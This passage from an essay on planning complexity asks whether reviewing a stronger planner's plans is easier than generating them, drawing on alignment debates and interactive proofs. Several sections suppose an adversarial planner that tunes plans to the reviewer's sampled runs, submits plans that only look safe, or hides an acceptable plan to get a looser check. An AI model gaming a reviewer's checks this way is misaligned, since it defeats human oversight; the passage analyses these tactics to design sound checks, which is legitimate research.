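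Only one test may count, as in the conformant proof. Here a second test would help even if the planner kept its variables the same, because the coins could fall differently. A setting that works 40% of the time would work at least once in two independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

The same two classes apply to plans that branch on what has happened so far, provided they contain no loops. With loops, evaluating a plan is as hard as finding one.

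### When success depends on short conditions

These hardness proofs use formulas with clauses of any length. For decades nobody knew whether MAJSAT stays hard if each clause has at most three terms, and several papers on planning and probabilistic inference claimed that it does. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved the opposite. For any fixed limit on clause length, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of all assignments, or any other fixed fraction, make the formula true.

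Part of the reason is that a formula with many unrelated clauses is rarely true. A clause of three terms is false in one case out of eight. If six such clauses share no variables, all of them hold in at most (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, of cases, so the algorithm can answer "no" at once. If no six such clauses exist, every clause contains at least one variable from some set of at most 15. With two terms per clause, fixing the values of the variables in such a set leaves at most one term in each clause, and counting becomes easy. With three terms, up to two remain and exact counting is still hard, so Akmal and Williams need a more elaborate argument about groups of overlapping clauses.

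E-MAJSAT is NP-complete when each clause has at most three terms, which puts it far below NP^PP. Suppose a plan succeeds if every condition on a list holds, and each condition depends on at most three coin tosses. Checking exactly whether the plan succeeds at least half the time is tractable, but choosing the best settings can still be as hard as any problem in NP.

The result depends on limiting the length of every clause, though. Akmal and Williams show that adding one clause of unlimited length makes the majority question NP-hard if the other clauses have up to three terms, and PP-complete if they have up to four. The wording of the threshold can also matter. With four terms per clause, checking for "at least half" is tractable, but checking for "more than half" is NP-complete. For example, the plan that starts with a coin toss succeeds with probability at least 1/2 whatever *F* is, but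 exceeds 1/2 only if *F* can be true. Compact planning descriptions can express clauses of any length, so plan evaluation in general remains PP-complete.

### How secure the gap is

The remaining gap for exact probabilistic planning, between PP and NP^PP, is also unproved. As with conformant plans, such a gap would imply that some plans are intractable to evaluate, because if PP were equal to P, NP and NP^PP would be too.

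The case that finding a probabilistic plan is harder than evaluating one exactly is weaker than the corresponding case for conformant plans. If coNP equaled Σ2P, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level, contradicting one of the most widely held beliefs in complexity theory. If PP equaled NP^PP, the hierarchy would lie inside PP, but no known argument shows that any of its levels would then become equal. The claim about probabilistic plans therefore depends on a separate conjecture, whose failure would have less serious known consequences.

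There is some indirect evidence that PP and NP^PP differ. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2002), describes an oracle that Richard Beigel constructed. If every program can use it, P^NP, the class of questions that a polynomial-time program can settle with an oracle for NP, is not contained in PP. NP^PP contains P^NP whatever oracle is added, so PP and NP^PP differ when programs have Beigel's. With an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem instead, the two classes are equal. A proof that the classes are equal, or that they differ, would therefore have to use some property of computation that doesn't hold with every added oracle, and many standard techniques use no such property.

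Computational Complexity also reports a theorem by Fortnow and Nick Reingold about polynomial-time programs that must write down all their PP questions before seeing any answers. Any problem such a program can solve could also be solved with a single PP question. Deciding whether at least one plan on a list of 1,000 meets its threshold is therefore still in PP, the same class as evaluating one plan. If finding a plan is harder than evaluating one, it's because the list of candidates is exponentially long or because the planner has to use earlier answers to choose its next question.

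### What simulation can establish

Simulating one run of a plan is easy even when evaluating the plan exactly is not. At each step, the program tosses coins with the probabilities stated in the model to decide which facts become true. Suppose it does this *N* times independently, and let p̂ be the share of runs that reach the goal. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, limits the chance that this estimate is far from the true success probability *p*:

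Pr(|p̂ − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

To keep the chance of such an error below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *N*:

*N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), this gives ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the number of facts or the length of the plan, so a plan with 2^1000 possible states needs no more runs than one with four, though each run takes longer. Raising the confidence by reducing δ to one in a million increases the number only to about 73,000. Reducing the maximum error to a tenth of a percentage point, with δ still at 0.001, increases it to 3.8 million.

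Sampling can therefore determine in polynomial time whether a plan passes, with as small a chance of error as the reviewer likes, if the plan's success probability is at least some fixed margin away from the threshold. With the same 99.9% confidence, about 620 runs are enough to show that three attempts at the sand castle succeed more than half the time. Telling this plan apart from the runner-up, which has one success fewer in 64, takes about 62,000 runs of each. If the plan that starts with a coin toss uses a formula with 40 variables that is true for only one assignment, it succeeds with probability 1/2 + 2^−41, and the inequality then requires more than 10²⁵ runs to detect the difference from 1/2. Evaluation is PP-hard because an exact answer requires resolving near-ties like this one.

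The reviewer doesn't know in advance whether a plan's chance of success is close to the threshold, but can allow for error by requiring a higher success rate in simulation. With a threshold of 95% and an error of one percentage point, they would approve only plans that succeed in at least 96% of simulated runs. A plan that truly succeeds 95% of the time or less then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of approval, while one that truly succeeds more than 97% of the time almost always passes. The reviewer will reject some plans in between that meet the threshold, but for most purposes this is a minor drawback.

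If the planner gains from approval, two further precautions matter. The first is a smaller δ, because a planner that submits 1,000 inadequate plans, each with a one in 1,000 chance of approval, has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. With δ at one in a million, which takes 73,000 runs, that chance is at most one in 1,000 for the whole series. The second is to keep the planner from knowing which random outcomes the reviewer will use. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the outcomes are independent of the plan, and a planner that could see them in advance might construct a plan to succeed in exactly those runs.

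### Finding a plan when a margin is allowed

More runs can remove even the need for secrecy. Suppose plans have 50 steps drawn from 20 actions, so that there are 20⁵⁰ of them. The reviewer draws all the random numbers for *N* runs beforehand and uses the same ones for every plan. The chance that the estimate is off by ε or more for any of the plans is at most

20⁵⁰ × 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

For ε = 0.01, about 787,000 runs bring this below 0.001. The number of plans has 66 digits, but the formula for *N* uses only its logarithm. Even a planner that studied every random number in these runs could not find a plan that passes by luck, except in the one case out of 1,000 where the draw was misleading.

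Once the random numbers are fixed, finding a plan becomes an NP problem, because a program can check whether a proposed plan succeeds in enough of the 787,000 runs by going through them. With the margin, neither task requires an exact count. Checking a plan drops from PP to polynomial time with coin tosses, and deciding whether one exists drops from NP^PP to roughly the level of NP. Complexity theorists call this second class MA, for Merlin and Arthur, where Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it using random numbers. They expect MA to equal NP, and Vereshchagin has proved that it lies inside PP. Finding a plan with a margin is therefore in a class no harder than that of evaluating a plan exactly.

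Littman and colleagues wrote in 1998 that simulation was not known to lower the worst-case complexity of finding approximately optimal solutions to probabilistic planning problems. The argument with shared random numbers does lower it for plans of limited length and a fixed margin, but not to P.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that finding a plan stays hard however wide the margin is. The proof starts from a formula with *m* clauses of three terms each. One clause is picked at random, and the plan sets the variables one after another without observing which clause was picked. The plan passes this round if its values make that clause true. A plan whose values satisfy the whole formula always passes. If no such values exist, every plan makes at least one clause false, so it passes with probability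 at most 1 − 1/*m*.

To widen the difference, Lusena and colleagues make the plan pass *m*² rounds in a row. With ten clauses there are 100 rounds, and the best plan either succeeds with certainty or has a success probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 3 in 100,000. A planner that could always find a plan within any constant factor of the best could tell these two cases apart, and so solve an NP-complete problem. Simulating the proposed plan once is nearly enough for the reviewer, because if no values satisfy the formula, any plan the planner submits will almost certainly fail in that run.

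Even under uncertainty, checking a plan for goals of this kind is easier than finding one, provided that P differs from NP. The same condition applies when the starting state is known. A reviewer can do the checking with an ordinary computer, so Leike's principle holds for these goals as long as the model's probabilities are right and a small margin is acceptable.

### Rare failures

An error of one percentage point is useless if the plan may fail only once in a million cases. When the reviewer expects no failures at all, a more direct calculation needs far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality. A plan with failure rate *q* gets through *N* runs without failing with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. To conclude with 95% confidence that *q* is below one in a million, the reviewer needs *N* large enough to bring

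(1 − 0.000001)^*N*

down to 0.05, and that takes about three million runs without a single failure. Hoeffding's inequality would have required nearly two trillion. If each run takes a second, three million runs take about 35 days on one machine. That is slow but possible, and the work is easy to divide among many machines.

Random testing is impractical for finding the failure in a plan that fails in only one of 2⁴⁰ possible initial states. A reviewer would need about 3.3 trillion runs to have a 95% chance of hitting that state, which would take roughly 104,000 years at one second per run. Testing every state once would take a third of the time and be certain to find the failure, so sampling has no advantage here.

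Whether such a failure matters depends on how cases arise. If all 2⁴⁰ states are equally likely, a plan that fails in one of them passes any ordinary threshold, and the reviewer who approves it after 38,000 runs has made no mistake. But often nobody knows the probabilities, or an opponent picks the case. A security plan with one weak combination fails every time against a burglar who knows that combination, however well the plan did in random tests.

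This reverses the order suggested by the complexity classes.

| What the plan must do | Checking | Finding a plan of polynomial length |
|---|---|---|
| Work in every case | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Exceed a success probability, decided exactly | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Exceed a success probability, with a margin | polynomial time by random sampling | NP-hard, and roughly at the level of NP |

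Of the two exact checks, the conformant one is in the lower complexity class, since PP contains coNP. But sampling helps it least, because it allows no margin of error. The reviewer must distinguish a plan that works in every case from one that fails in a single case out of 2^*n*, though their success probabilities differ by only 2^−*n*. After 38,000 runs, a reviewer knows a plan's success rate to within a percentage point but very little about whether it always works.

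A reviewer can make the check feasible by requiring that a plan rarely fails, rather than that it never fails. If about 30,000 simulated runs produce no failures, the reviewer can claim with 95% confidence that the plan fails in at most one in 10,000 cases. This weaker guarantee is good enough only if people can tolerate an occasional failure and the simulation draws cases with the same probabilities as they occur in practice.

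## Cases where checking is as hard as finding, or harder

The argument for review assumes that checking a plan is easier than finding one. Given the usual conjectures, the results so far support this for fixed sequences of actions. But the guess-and-check method behind those results only puts an upper bound on how hard it is to find a plan, by showing that plan existence is in NP^C when validation is in C. It doesn't show that finding is harder than checking, because there may be a better way to find a plan than guessing.

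In the conformant example with the light, validating the one-step plan "test" is coNP-complete. Adding a switch that always turns the light on gives every problem of this kind the valid plan "press the switch". Finding a plan is then trivial, but validating "test" is as hard as before. If a planner submits "test" anyway, the reviewer has a harder problem than the planner had.

Within a family of problems, checking a plan can be harder than deciding whether one exists, but this can't hold across all planning problems with fixed sequences. Adding a step counter can turn any problem into a new one that allows only the sequence under review. The new problem has a valid plan exactly when that sequence is valid. A method that could decide, for every problem, whether a valid plan exists could therefore also validate every fixed sequence.

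The number of plans that work also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares generating a correct answer with verifying one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can generate it can verify another answer by comparing it with their own. As the share of correct answers grows, it gets easier to find one by chance. Three of the eight three-step plans for the sand castle succeed more than half the time, so someone who drew plans at random with replacement would need about 2.7 evaluations on average to find one. However, the number of correct answers alone doesn't determine which task is harder. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and recognising an odd number is as easy as naming one.

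### Plans with loops

A looping plan can repeat its steps. For the sand castle, the plan "keep trying to erect the castle until it stands" fits on one line and eventually succeeds with probability 1. Littman and colleagues prove that, when the problem is described compactly, evaluating a looping plan and deciding whether a suitable one exists are both PSPACE-complete. Both results hold even when the starting state is known and actions have predictable effects, conditions that make a fixed sequence of steps easy to check.

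The proof starts from any program that uses polynomial memory. The facts in the planning problem describe the contents of the memory, and a single action, "compute", carries out the program's next step. The plan repeats this action until the program answers "yes". To check the plan, a reviewer has to find out whether the program ever does so, and it may go through exponentially many memory states first. With 70 true-or-false facts there are about 10²¹ states. A machine simulating a billion steps per second could need more than 37,000 years to follow the loop to its end.

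Finding a looping plan is in PSPACE, like checking one, because a program can try every plan of the permitted size in turn and reuse the same memory for each. Finding a plan is also no easier than checking one. The proof uses a problem with only one action, so the planner has no real choice, and a plan exists exactly when the one-line loop works.

This equality doesn't depend on a conjecture, unlike the gaps between coNP and Σ2P and between PP and NP^PP. The planner may still do more work than the reviewer, since it may have to evaluate many plans, but PSPACE is too coarse a class to show the difference.

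A reviewer can avoid some of these checks by asking for a limit on repetitions. Seventeen attempts at the sand castle have a more than 99% chance of producing a success, so a fixed sequence is almost as good as the loop. This works when every round has a reasonable chance of finishing the job. It doesn't help with the "compute" loop, which may need nearly all of its 10²¹ rounds.

If the problem's description lists every state, evaluating a looping plan is tractable, but finding one of limited size is NP-complete. Finding the best plan becomes tractable if the plan can have at least as many steps as there are states, or as there are actions. A tighter limit can force the planner to use the same action in different situations, and it is hard to work out how to do that without making the plan worse. A reviewer who insists on a very short plan can therefore make an easy planning problem hard.

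### Plans that leave the order open

A partially ordered plan lists the steps but doesn't fully determine their order. In an example from Littman and colleagues, a plan for the sand castle has three digs and two attempts to build it, and the ordering rules allow two sequences. Digging three times and then making both attempts succeeds with probability 0.65625. Digging twice, making an attempt, digging again and making the other attempt succeeds with probability 0.671875. If the threshold is 0.66, the plan passes only in the second order.

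Littman and colleagues therefore define three ways to judge such a plan, by its best order, its worst order, or the average over all permitted orders. The table gives their results and those for loops. Each problem is complete for the class shown. PL, which lies inside P, contains majority questions that a program can answer with very little memory.

| Kind of plan | Problem description | Checking | Finding |
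|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | compact | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Partially ordered, best order | compact | NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Partially ordered, worst order | compact | coNP^PP | NP^PP |
| Partially ordered, average | compact | PP | NP^PP |
| With loops | lists every state | PL | NP |
| Partially ordered, best order | lists every state | NP | NP |
| Partially ordered, worst order | lists every state | coNP | NP |
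| Partially ordered, average | lists every state | PP | NP |

Some plans list steps without fixing their order. Judging such a plan by its best order is as hard as finding a plan, because the reviewer has to find that order and so do much of the planning. Twenty steps with no ordering rules can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

The worst order matters if the people who carry out the plan can choose the order. With a compact description, checking is then in coNP^PP, which contains the problems in NP^PP with their yes and no answers swapped. An oracle for either class can therefore be used to solve problems in the other, so the reviewer again has no clear advantage.

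The clearest reversal occurs when plans are judged by their average and the description lists every state. Checking is then PP-complete, while finding is NP-complete. PP contains NP, so checking is at least as hard as finding. It is harder unless PP equals NP, which would also make NP equal to coNP.

A fixed sequence counts as a partially ordered plan with only one permitted order, so its best, worst and average results are the same. An average can't exceed the best result, so if a partially ordered plan passes on average, at least one of its sequences passes too. A passing partially ordered plan therefore exists exactly when a passing sequence does, and when every state is listed, deciding whether one exists is in NP. Guessing a partially ordered plan and evaluating it would show only that this problem is in NP^PP.

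The planner can choose a form of plan that is easy to check, but a validator has to deal with whatever form it receives. The remedy is to accept only fixed sequences of steps. Every solvable problem remains solvable under this restriction, but the steps can no longer be reordered later. If a plan is supposed to work in every order, reviewers can choose one order themselves and evaluate only that sequence.

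### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people who think checking is easier than finding because they believe P differs from NP are considering only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

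A commenter objected that verifying any program should be compared with generating all programs that halt, which is also impossible. That comparison makes the two tasks symmetrical, but it doesn't match how review works, because a planner has to produce only one plan and the reviewer doesn't choose which one.

Another commenter gave an example that doesn't depend on an unsolvable problem. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking is easy if the generator also provides the two primes, because a computer can quickly confirm that they are prime and multiply them to check the product. A reviewer can ask for this kind of evidence whenever the planner has it.

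Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth with the example of a pile of sand that has to be more than six inches tall. A person can make a 12-inch pile and be sure it is tall enough. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the person who asked for the pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can tell the programmer to try again. In the example with the light, the reviewer would send back "test" and wait for "press the switch".

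Wentworth answered that verification is hard when a condition has to hold for all inputs, and more generally when an adversary is involved. An adversary would look for flawed plans that pass the reviewer's test and also look sound to the reviewer. In his view, everyday checking seems easy because people don't expect it to catch everything. Reviewers of scientific papers, for example, don't have to find every error. Christiano replied that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegation, and that people can usually confirm a fault once someone points it out.

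Whether Christiano's remedy works depends on how the reviewer decides that a plan is clearly acceptable. If the reviewer goes by impression, Wentworth's objection is strong, since a planner that gains from approval may find plans that only look safe. But if the reviewer uses a sound check, even an adversarial planner that knows the check well can't get an invalid plan through. Christiano's point about a meaningful chance of detection applies when people can absorb an occasional failure, but it doesn't justify approving a plan whose first failure could be a disaster.

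Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, used complexity theory to defend the principle. P and NP classify yes-or-no questions, not particular systems for proving the answers. If some method finds a proof whenever the answer to a question is "yes" and reports failure otherwise, a verifier can run that method and accept if it succeeds, without needing a written proof. Verification therefore can't be harder than generation when the proof system can be chosen freely. Kosoy notes that this is trivial. The substantial claim is that for some problems verification is tractable in some proof system while generation is intractable in all of them.

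Her argument is correct, but under it the reviewer checks whether any valid plan exists, rather than whether this plan is valid. In the light example, the reviewer would ignore "test", find that pressing the switch works and use that plan. This requires a planning method that the reviewer trusts and has the computing power to run, and someone who relies on a stronger planner probably has neither. The argument also allows checking to be exactly as hard as finding. Looping plans with compact descriptions are likely to remain a problem under any proof system, because if short, quickly checkable proofs could always show that a suitable plan exists, PSPACE would equal NP.

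Even a sound check protects the reviewer only if the model and the goal are right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most real-world problems lie outside NP. One example is choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a test for that, and he couldn't judge a supposed proof either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A commenter correctly pointed out that this isn't a computational problem, so complexity classes don't apply. But somebody still has to state the goal before anyone can validate a plan, and none of the complexity results measure how hard that is.

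### Refusing plans that are hard to check

Christiano's remedy becomes a general policy if the reviewer chooses a fast, sound check in advance and refuses every plan that doesn't pass. The planner can attach any short evidence that the check requires. Checking is then in P by design, and deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is in NP, because the plan and its evidence are short and a program can check them quickly. This puts the reviewer and planner in much the same position as in classical planning. Many websites have a similar policy, as one commenter on Wentworth's post observed. They accept only a simpler format, such as Markdown, because it is hard to verify that a user's HTML is harmless.

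For conformant plans, Chitta Baral and Tran Cao Son proposed a check called the 0-approximation. Instead of following every possible state, it labels each fact as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. For each action in the plan, the checker does the following:

1. It refuses the plan unless the action's preconditions are known to be true.
2. It applies every effect whose condition is known to hold.
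3. If an effect's condition might hold, it marks any fact that the effect could change as unknown.
4. It leaves all other labels as they are.

The plan passes if every part of the goal is known to be true at the end. Checking this requires reading each action's description once. The check is sound because a fact counts as known only if it has the same value whichever initial state is real.

In *Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints*, Son, Tu and colleagues describe two checks of the same kind that can also handle rules linking one fact to another. In one of their test problems, a robot must clean 100 objects in each of five rooms without knowing which are already clean. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible initial states, but a single set of labels covers them all. Their planners found a plan of 504 actions, which a checker can validate in one pass through the actions.

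Deciding whether any plan passes one of these approximate checks is NP-complete if a single set of labels describes the start. Without the approximation, the problem is Σ2P-complete. The approximation also gives the planner far fewer situations to consider. Five facts allow 3⁵, or 243, combinations of labels, compared with more than four billion sets of possible states.

The main weakness of the 0-approximation is that it doesn't reason by cases. Suppose an action turns on a light if *a* is true and also if *a* is false. The light is certain to come on, but neither condition is known to hold, so the check rejects the plan. For the same reason, it rejects the 12-move plan for the robot on the grid if the description gives only the effect of each move from each cell. After one move left, the robot can't be in column 5, because it either started there and left or was never there. The check doesn't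 combine these two cases, so it still marks column 5 as unknown.

One remedy is to run the check separately for each combination of values the unknown facts could take. Ten true-or-false facts require 1,024 runs, which a computer can easily do, but 60 require more than 10¹⁸.

Palacios and Geffner's *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) uses cases more selectively. It translates a conformant problem with predictable actions into a classical one. The translation adds facts of the form "*L* must be true if *t* was true at the start", where *t* is an assumption about the initial state. For the grid, one such fact is "the robot must be in column 4 if it started in column 5". If all five possible starting columns lead to column 3, the robot must be there. An ordinary classical planner can then look for a plan, and an ordinary checker can validate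 it.

A complete version of the translation loses no valid plans, but its size grows exponentially with the problem's width, a measure Grastien and Scala also use. If the unknowns are true-or-false and the width is ten, 1,024 assumptions are enough for each precondition or part of the goal, however many facts are unknown in total, but a width of 40 may require more than a trillion. Palacios and Geffner report that the width stays within a fixed limit in most benchmark problems. Their translation is the basis of T0, the best-performing conformant planner at the 2006 International Planning Competition.

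A reviewer can therefore check a plan exactly and quickly when the width is small. When the width is large, the reviewer can use fewer assumptions, which keeps the check sound but makes it reject some valid plans. With no assumptions, the check works much like the 0-approximation.

### The cost of refusal

Refusing a valid plan does little harm if another plan for the same goal passes the check. The harm is greater when a problem has a valid plan but none that passes. If NP and coNP differ, no fast, sound check for conformant planning can eliminate such problems, though a better check can reduce their number. If such a check did accept at least one plan for every solvable problem, that plan and its evidence would be a short proof that the problem is solvable. Plan existence would then be in NP, which is possible only if NP equals coNP.

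Experiments that Son and colleagues published in 2005 give some idea of how often this happens. They compared two planners that use their approximations with two that reason about the possible states exactly, KACMBP and Conformant-FF. Each planner had half an hour for each of 39 problems, 23 from established benchmark domains and 16 from domains Son and colleagues designed.

| Planner | Solved, established domains (of 23) | Solved, new domains (of 16) |
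|---|---|---|
| Each of the two approximate planners | 21 | 16 |
| KACMBP | 22 | 11 |
| Conformant-FF | 19 | 9 |

The approximate planners' lead comes entirely from the new domains. Half of the new problems involve rows of dominoes, which Son and colleagues designed to show the advantage of handling linked facts directly. On established benchmarks, the approximate planners did about as well as their competitors. Incompleteness therefore did little harm to their overall results, and Son and colleagues call it "a reasonable price for gaining efficiency".

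Son and colleagues also write that their planners could solve all the benchmarks from the literature, but in their results both planners ran out of time on the two largest delivery problems. Conformant-FF solved each of these in less than 0.2 seconds, so valid plans exist. They blame the rule that guides their planners' search. This is plausible, because on a smaller delivery problem the approximate planners needed 106 steps where Conformant-FF needed 24. But we can't tell from the timeouts whether the larger problems had any plans that the approximate checks would accept. Running Conformant-FF's plans through those checks would show whether the checks reject them.

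A reviewer who rejects plans may also be unable to tell whether an acceptable one exists. If the planner reports that it has found none, there may be none, it may not have searched well enough, or it may be hiding one because it would benefit from a looser check. An acceptable plan would prove that one exists, but there may be no short proof that none does, because "no plan passes the check" is a coNP claim. The reviewer may therefore have to decide whether to relax the check or give up the goal without knowing whether any plan could pass the current check.

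## What a relative advantage is worth when neither task is feasible

A reviewer who accepts only plans that pass a fast check will sometimes give up a goal that a valid plan could have reached. The reviewer could instead check such a plan in full, but that may take exponential time. Whether that is practical depends on the size of the problem and the speed of the reviewer's computer, which a complexity class doesn't specify.

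It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- Validating plans is easier than generating them.
- This reviewer, with the time and tools available, can validate this plan.
- A person without a computer can validate this plan.

The complexity results support only the claim that validation is easier, and even that depends on unproved conjectures. Justifying review requires the claim about this particular reviewer, while the phrase "human review" suggests the claim about an unaided person.

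### Forty unknown facts

Suppose a conformant plan has 20 steps, each chosen from 10 actions, and must work whatever the values of 40 independent yes-or-no facts. There are 10²⁰ possible plans and 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) initial states. A computer can run a plan from a million initial states per second, while a person working with pencil and paper without breaks can run it from one per minute.

The computer can check one plan in about 13 days, while the person would need two million years. Trying every plan from every state would take the computer up to 1.1 × 10³² runs, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ years. The table gives the corresponding figures for other numbers of unknown facts.

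| Unknown facts | Checking one plan by computer | Checking one plan by hand | Trying all plans by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 seconds | 17 hours | 3 × 10⁹ years |
| 20 | 1 second | 2 years | 3 × 10¹² years |
| 40 | 13 days | 2 million years | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 60 | 37,000 years | 2 × 10¹² years | 4 × 10²⁴ years |

In every row, checking is 10²⁰ times faster than exhaustive search, but the computer time per check rises from a thousandth of a second to 37,000 years. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the size of the advantage whether they can use it.

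The planner's task is easier than exhaustive search suggests, because a planner can drop a plan at its first failure. If every invalid plan fails from at least half of the initial states, two random runs are enough on average to find a failure. Trying all the plans then takes about 2 × 10²⁰ runs, or six million years, which is still about 180 million times as long as checking one valid plan.

Let *V* be the number of runs it takes to check a plan and *G* the number it takes to find one. The complexity results compare *V* with *G*. For reviewers to be able to judge a plan they couldn't have found, the number of runs they can afford, *B*, has to lie between the two:

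*V* ≤ *B* < *G*.

With 40 unknown facts and exhaustive search, that range runs from about 10¹² to 10³² runs. A computer reaches the low end in 13 days. A person doing one run a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would complete 4.8 million runs in a 40-year career, enough to check one plan with 22 unknown facts. The gap therefore helps only a reviewer who has a computer, though for that reviewer it is decisive.

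### When the advantage is idle

A sceptic could argue that the relative advantage is worth nothing. When the problem is large enough, a reviewer limited to polynomial time can't finish either checking a plan or searching for one, so it doesn't matter that checking is in a lower complexity class. A reviewer who approves a plan without completing the check provides no assurance beyond the planner's own.

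That last step is nearly right when faults are rare. Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are valid and each of the others fails from exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ initial states. A reviewer who tests a million random states and finds no failure raises their confidence in the plan from 90% to about 90.00001%. Testing half of the states takes the computer more than six days and raises it only to 94.7%.

An incomplete check is worth much more when faults are common. If invalid plans fail from 1% of the states, 500 random runs without a failure raise the reviewer's confidence that the plan is valid from 90% to 99.9%. A person could do those runs by hand in a little over eight hours. So the sceptic is right that review can't guarantee a plan is free of rare faults, but wrong to dismiss all incomplete checks.

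Polynomial time is also too strict a limit for a single case. It concerns how a method's running time grows with the size of the problem, whereas a reviewer has one plan of a known size. Running a plan from every initial state takes exponential time, but with 40 unknown facts it finishes in 13 days on one computer, or in 18 minutes on 1,000. But growth matters if better planners take on larger problems. In 13 days, 1,000 computers can handle only about ten more unknown facts than one computer can.

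### A planner that knows its plan is valid

The case for the advantage is stronger when the planner has established that its plan is valid. It may have run the plan from every initial state, found a proof, or used a construction method that always produces valid plans. A reviewer with a record of that validation can repeat it and skip the plans that the planner tried and dropped, so checking the plan need not take more computation than finding it did.

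Reviewing a plan may take far less computation than finding one, even when both are intractable. If the planner fully checked 1,000 plans of similar difficulty before it found a valid one, a reviewer with a thousandth of its computing power can review plans as fast as the planner produces them. The gap between coNP (checking) and Σ2P (finding) suggests that such cases exist. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, a planner that does only polynomial work apart from its checks can't solve every problem with a polynomial number of checks, while the reviewer needs only one per plan.

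But a planner with good heuristics may find a valid plan at the first attempt and spend nearly all its effort confirming it. If the confirmation took 13 days, a reviewer with a hundredth of the planner's computing power would need three and a half years. Checking an answer can even take as much work as finding it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where verifying the answer often takes as long as working it out.

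A reviewer much weaker than the planner can sometimes check a plan by questioning the planner. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a reviewer who works in polynomial time and uses random numbers can question an untrusted but very powerful prover to verify any claim that a program could settle with polynomial memory. One such claim is that a plan works from every initial state. The sceptic overlooks this possibility by assuming that the reviewer works alone.

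One method of this kind, the sum-check protocol, verifies a claim about the number of failures. Suppose there are two unknown facts, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false, and the plan fails only when *a* is true and *b* is false. The expression *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*(1 − *b*) is then 1 in the failing state and 0 in the other three, so it adds up to 1 over the four states. A dishonest planner claims that it adds up to 0, and the reviewer proceeds as follows:

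1. The reviewer asks for *f*(*a*, 0) + *f*(*a*, 1) as a formula in *a*. The true formula is simply *a*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the planner. It sends a false formula instead, such as the constant 0.
2. The reviewer picks a random value for *a*, say 7. The true formula gives 7 there, but the planner's gives 0, so the planner now has to defend the claim that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 0.
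3. The reviewer asks for *f*(7, *b*) as a formula in *b*. The true formula, 7(1 − *b*), would expose the planner again, so it sends another false one.
4. The reviewer picks a random value for *b*, say 4, and calculates *f*(7, 4) = −21. The planner's formula gives a different value unless the planner guessed that the reviewer would pick 4, so the reviewer rejects the plan.

The method works because two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lying planner can escape detection only if the reviewer happens to pick the crossing point. With 40 facts there are 40 rounds. If each fact appears at most ten times in the expression and the random numbers come from a range of about 10¹⁸, the probability that a false claim goes undetected is below 10⁻¹⁵. The reviewer has to check 40 short formulas and evaluate the expression once, which a phone can do in less than a second. The planner has to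 do about 11 times the work of running every case.

Plans whose failures are hard to write as a short expression need a more elaborate protocol. A planner could also use this kind of exchange to show that no plan passes the reviewer's fast check, so the reviewer knows when to relax the check or give up the goal. But the planner still has to do an exponential amount of work. With 80 unknown facts, it couldn't complete its side of the sum-check protocol, even if it knew from a clever argument that its plan was valid. It would have to send the argument instead.

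In the cases so far, a program could tell whether each run succeeded. Sometimes only a person can, for instance when the goal is a contract in which every passage is acceptable. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat such human judgments as answers from an oracle and ask how a single untrusted prover can convince a reviewer using only a few of these judgments. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every one of many judgments, the reviewer has to check them all.

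Chen and colleagues get around this for computations they call robust, where the result stays the same if at most a small share ε of the judgments changes. In outline, the prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers and proves that the result follows from the list. The reviewer then asks a person a few of the questions. A list with many wrong answers is likely to fail this spot check, and a few wrong answers can't change the result. In their protocol for robust computations that needs the fewest human judgments, the number of judgments grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of how many the whole computation uses. That protocol protects only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time.

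Validating a conformant plan isn't robust, because one failure among 2⁴⁰ runs changes the verdict. If a person had to judge each run, the protocol couldn't spare them that work. Checking that a plan with a 99% success rate meets a 95% threshold is robust, since changing 3% of the judgments would still leave it above the threshold. A reviewer could estimate a plain success rate by sampling, but the protocols also cover computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

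### Plans submitted on a guess

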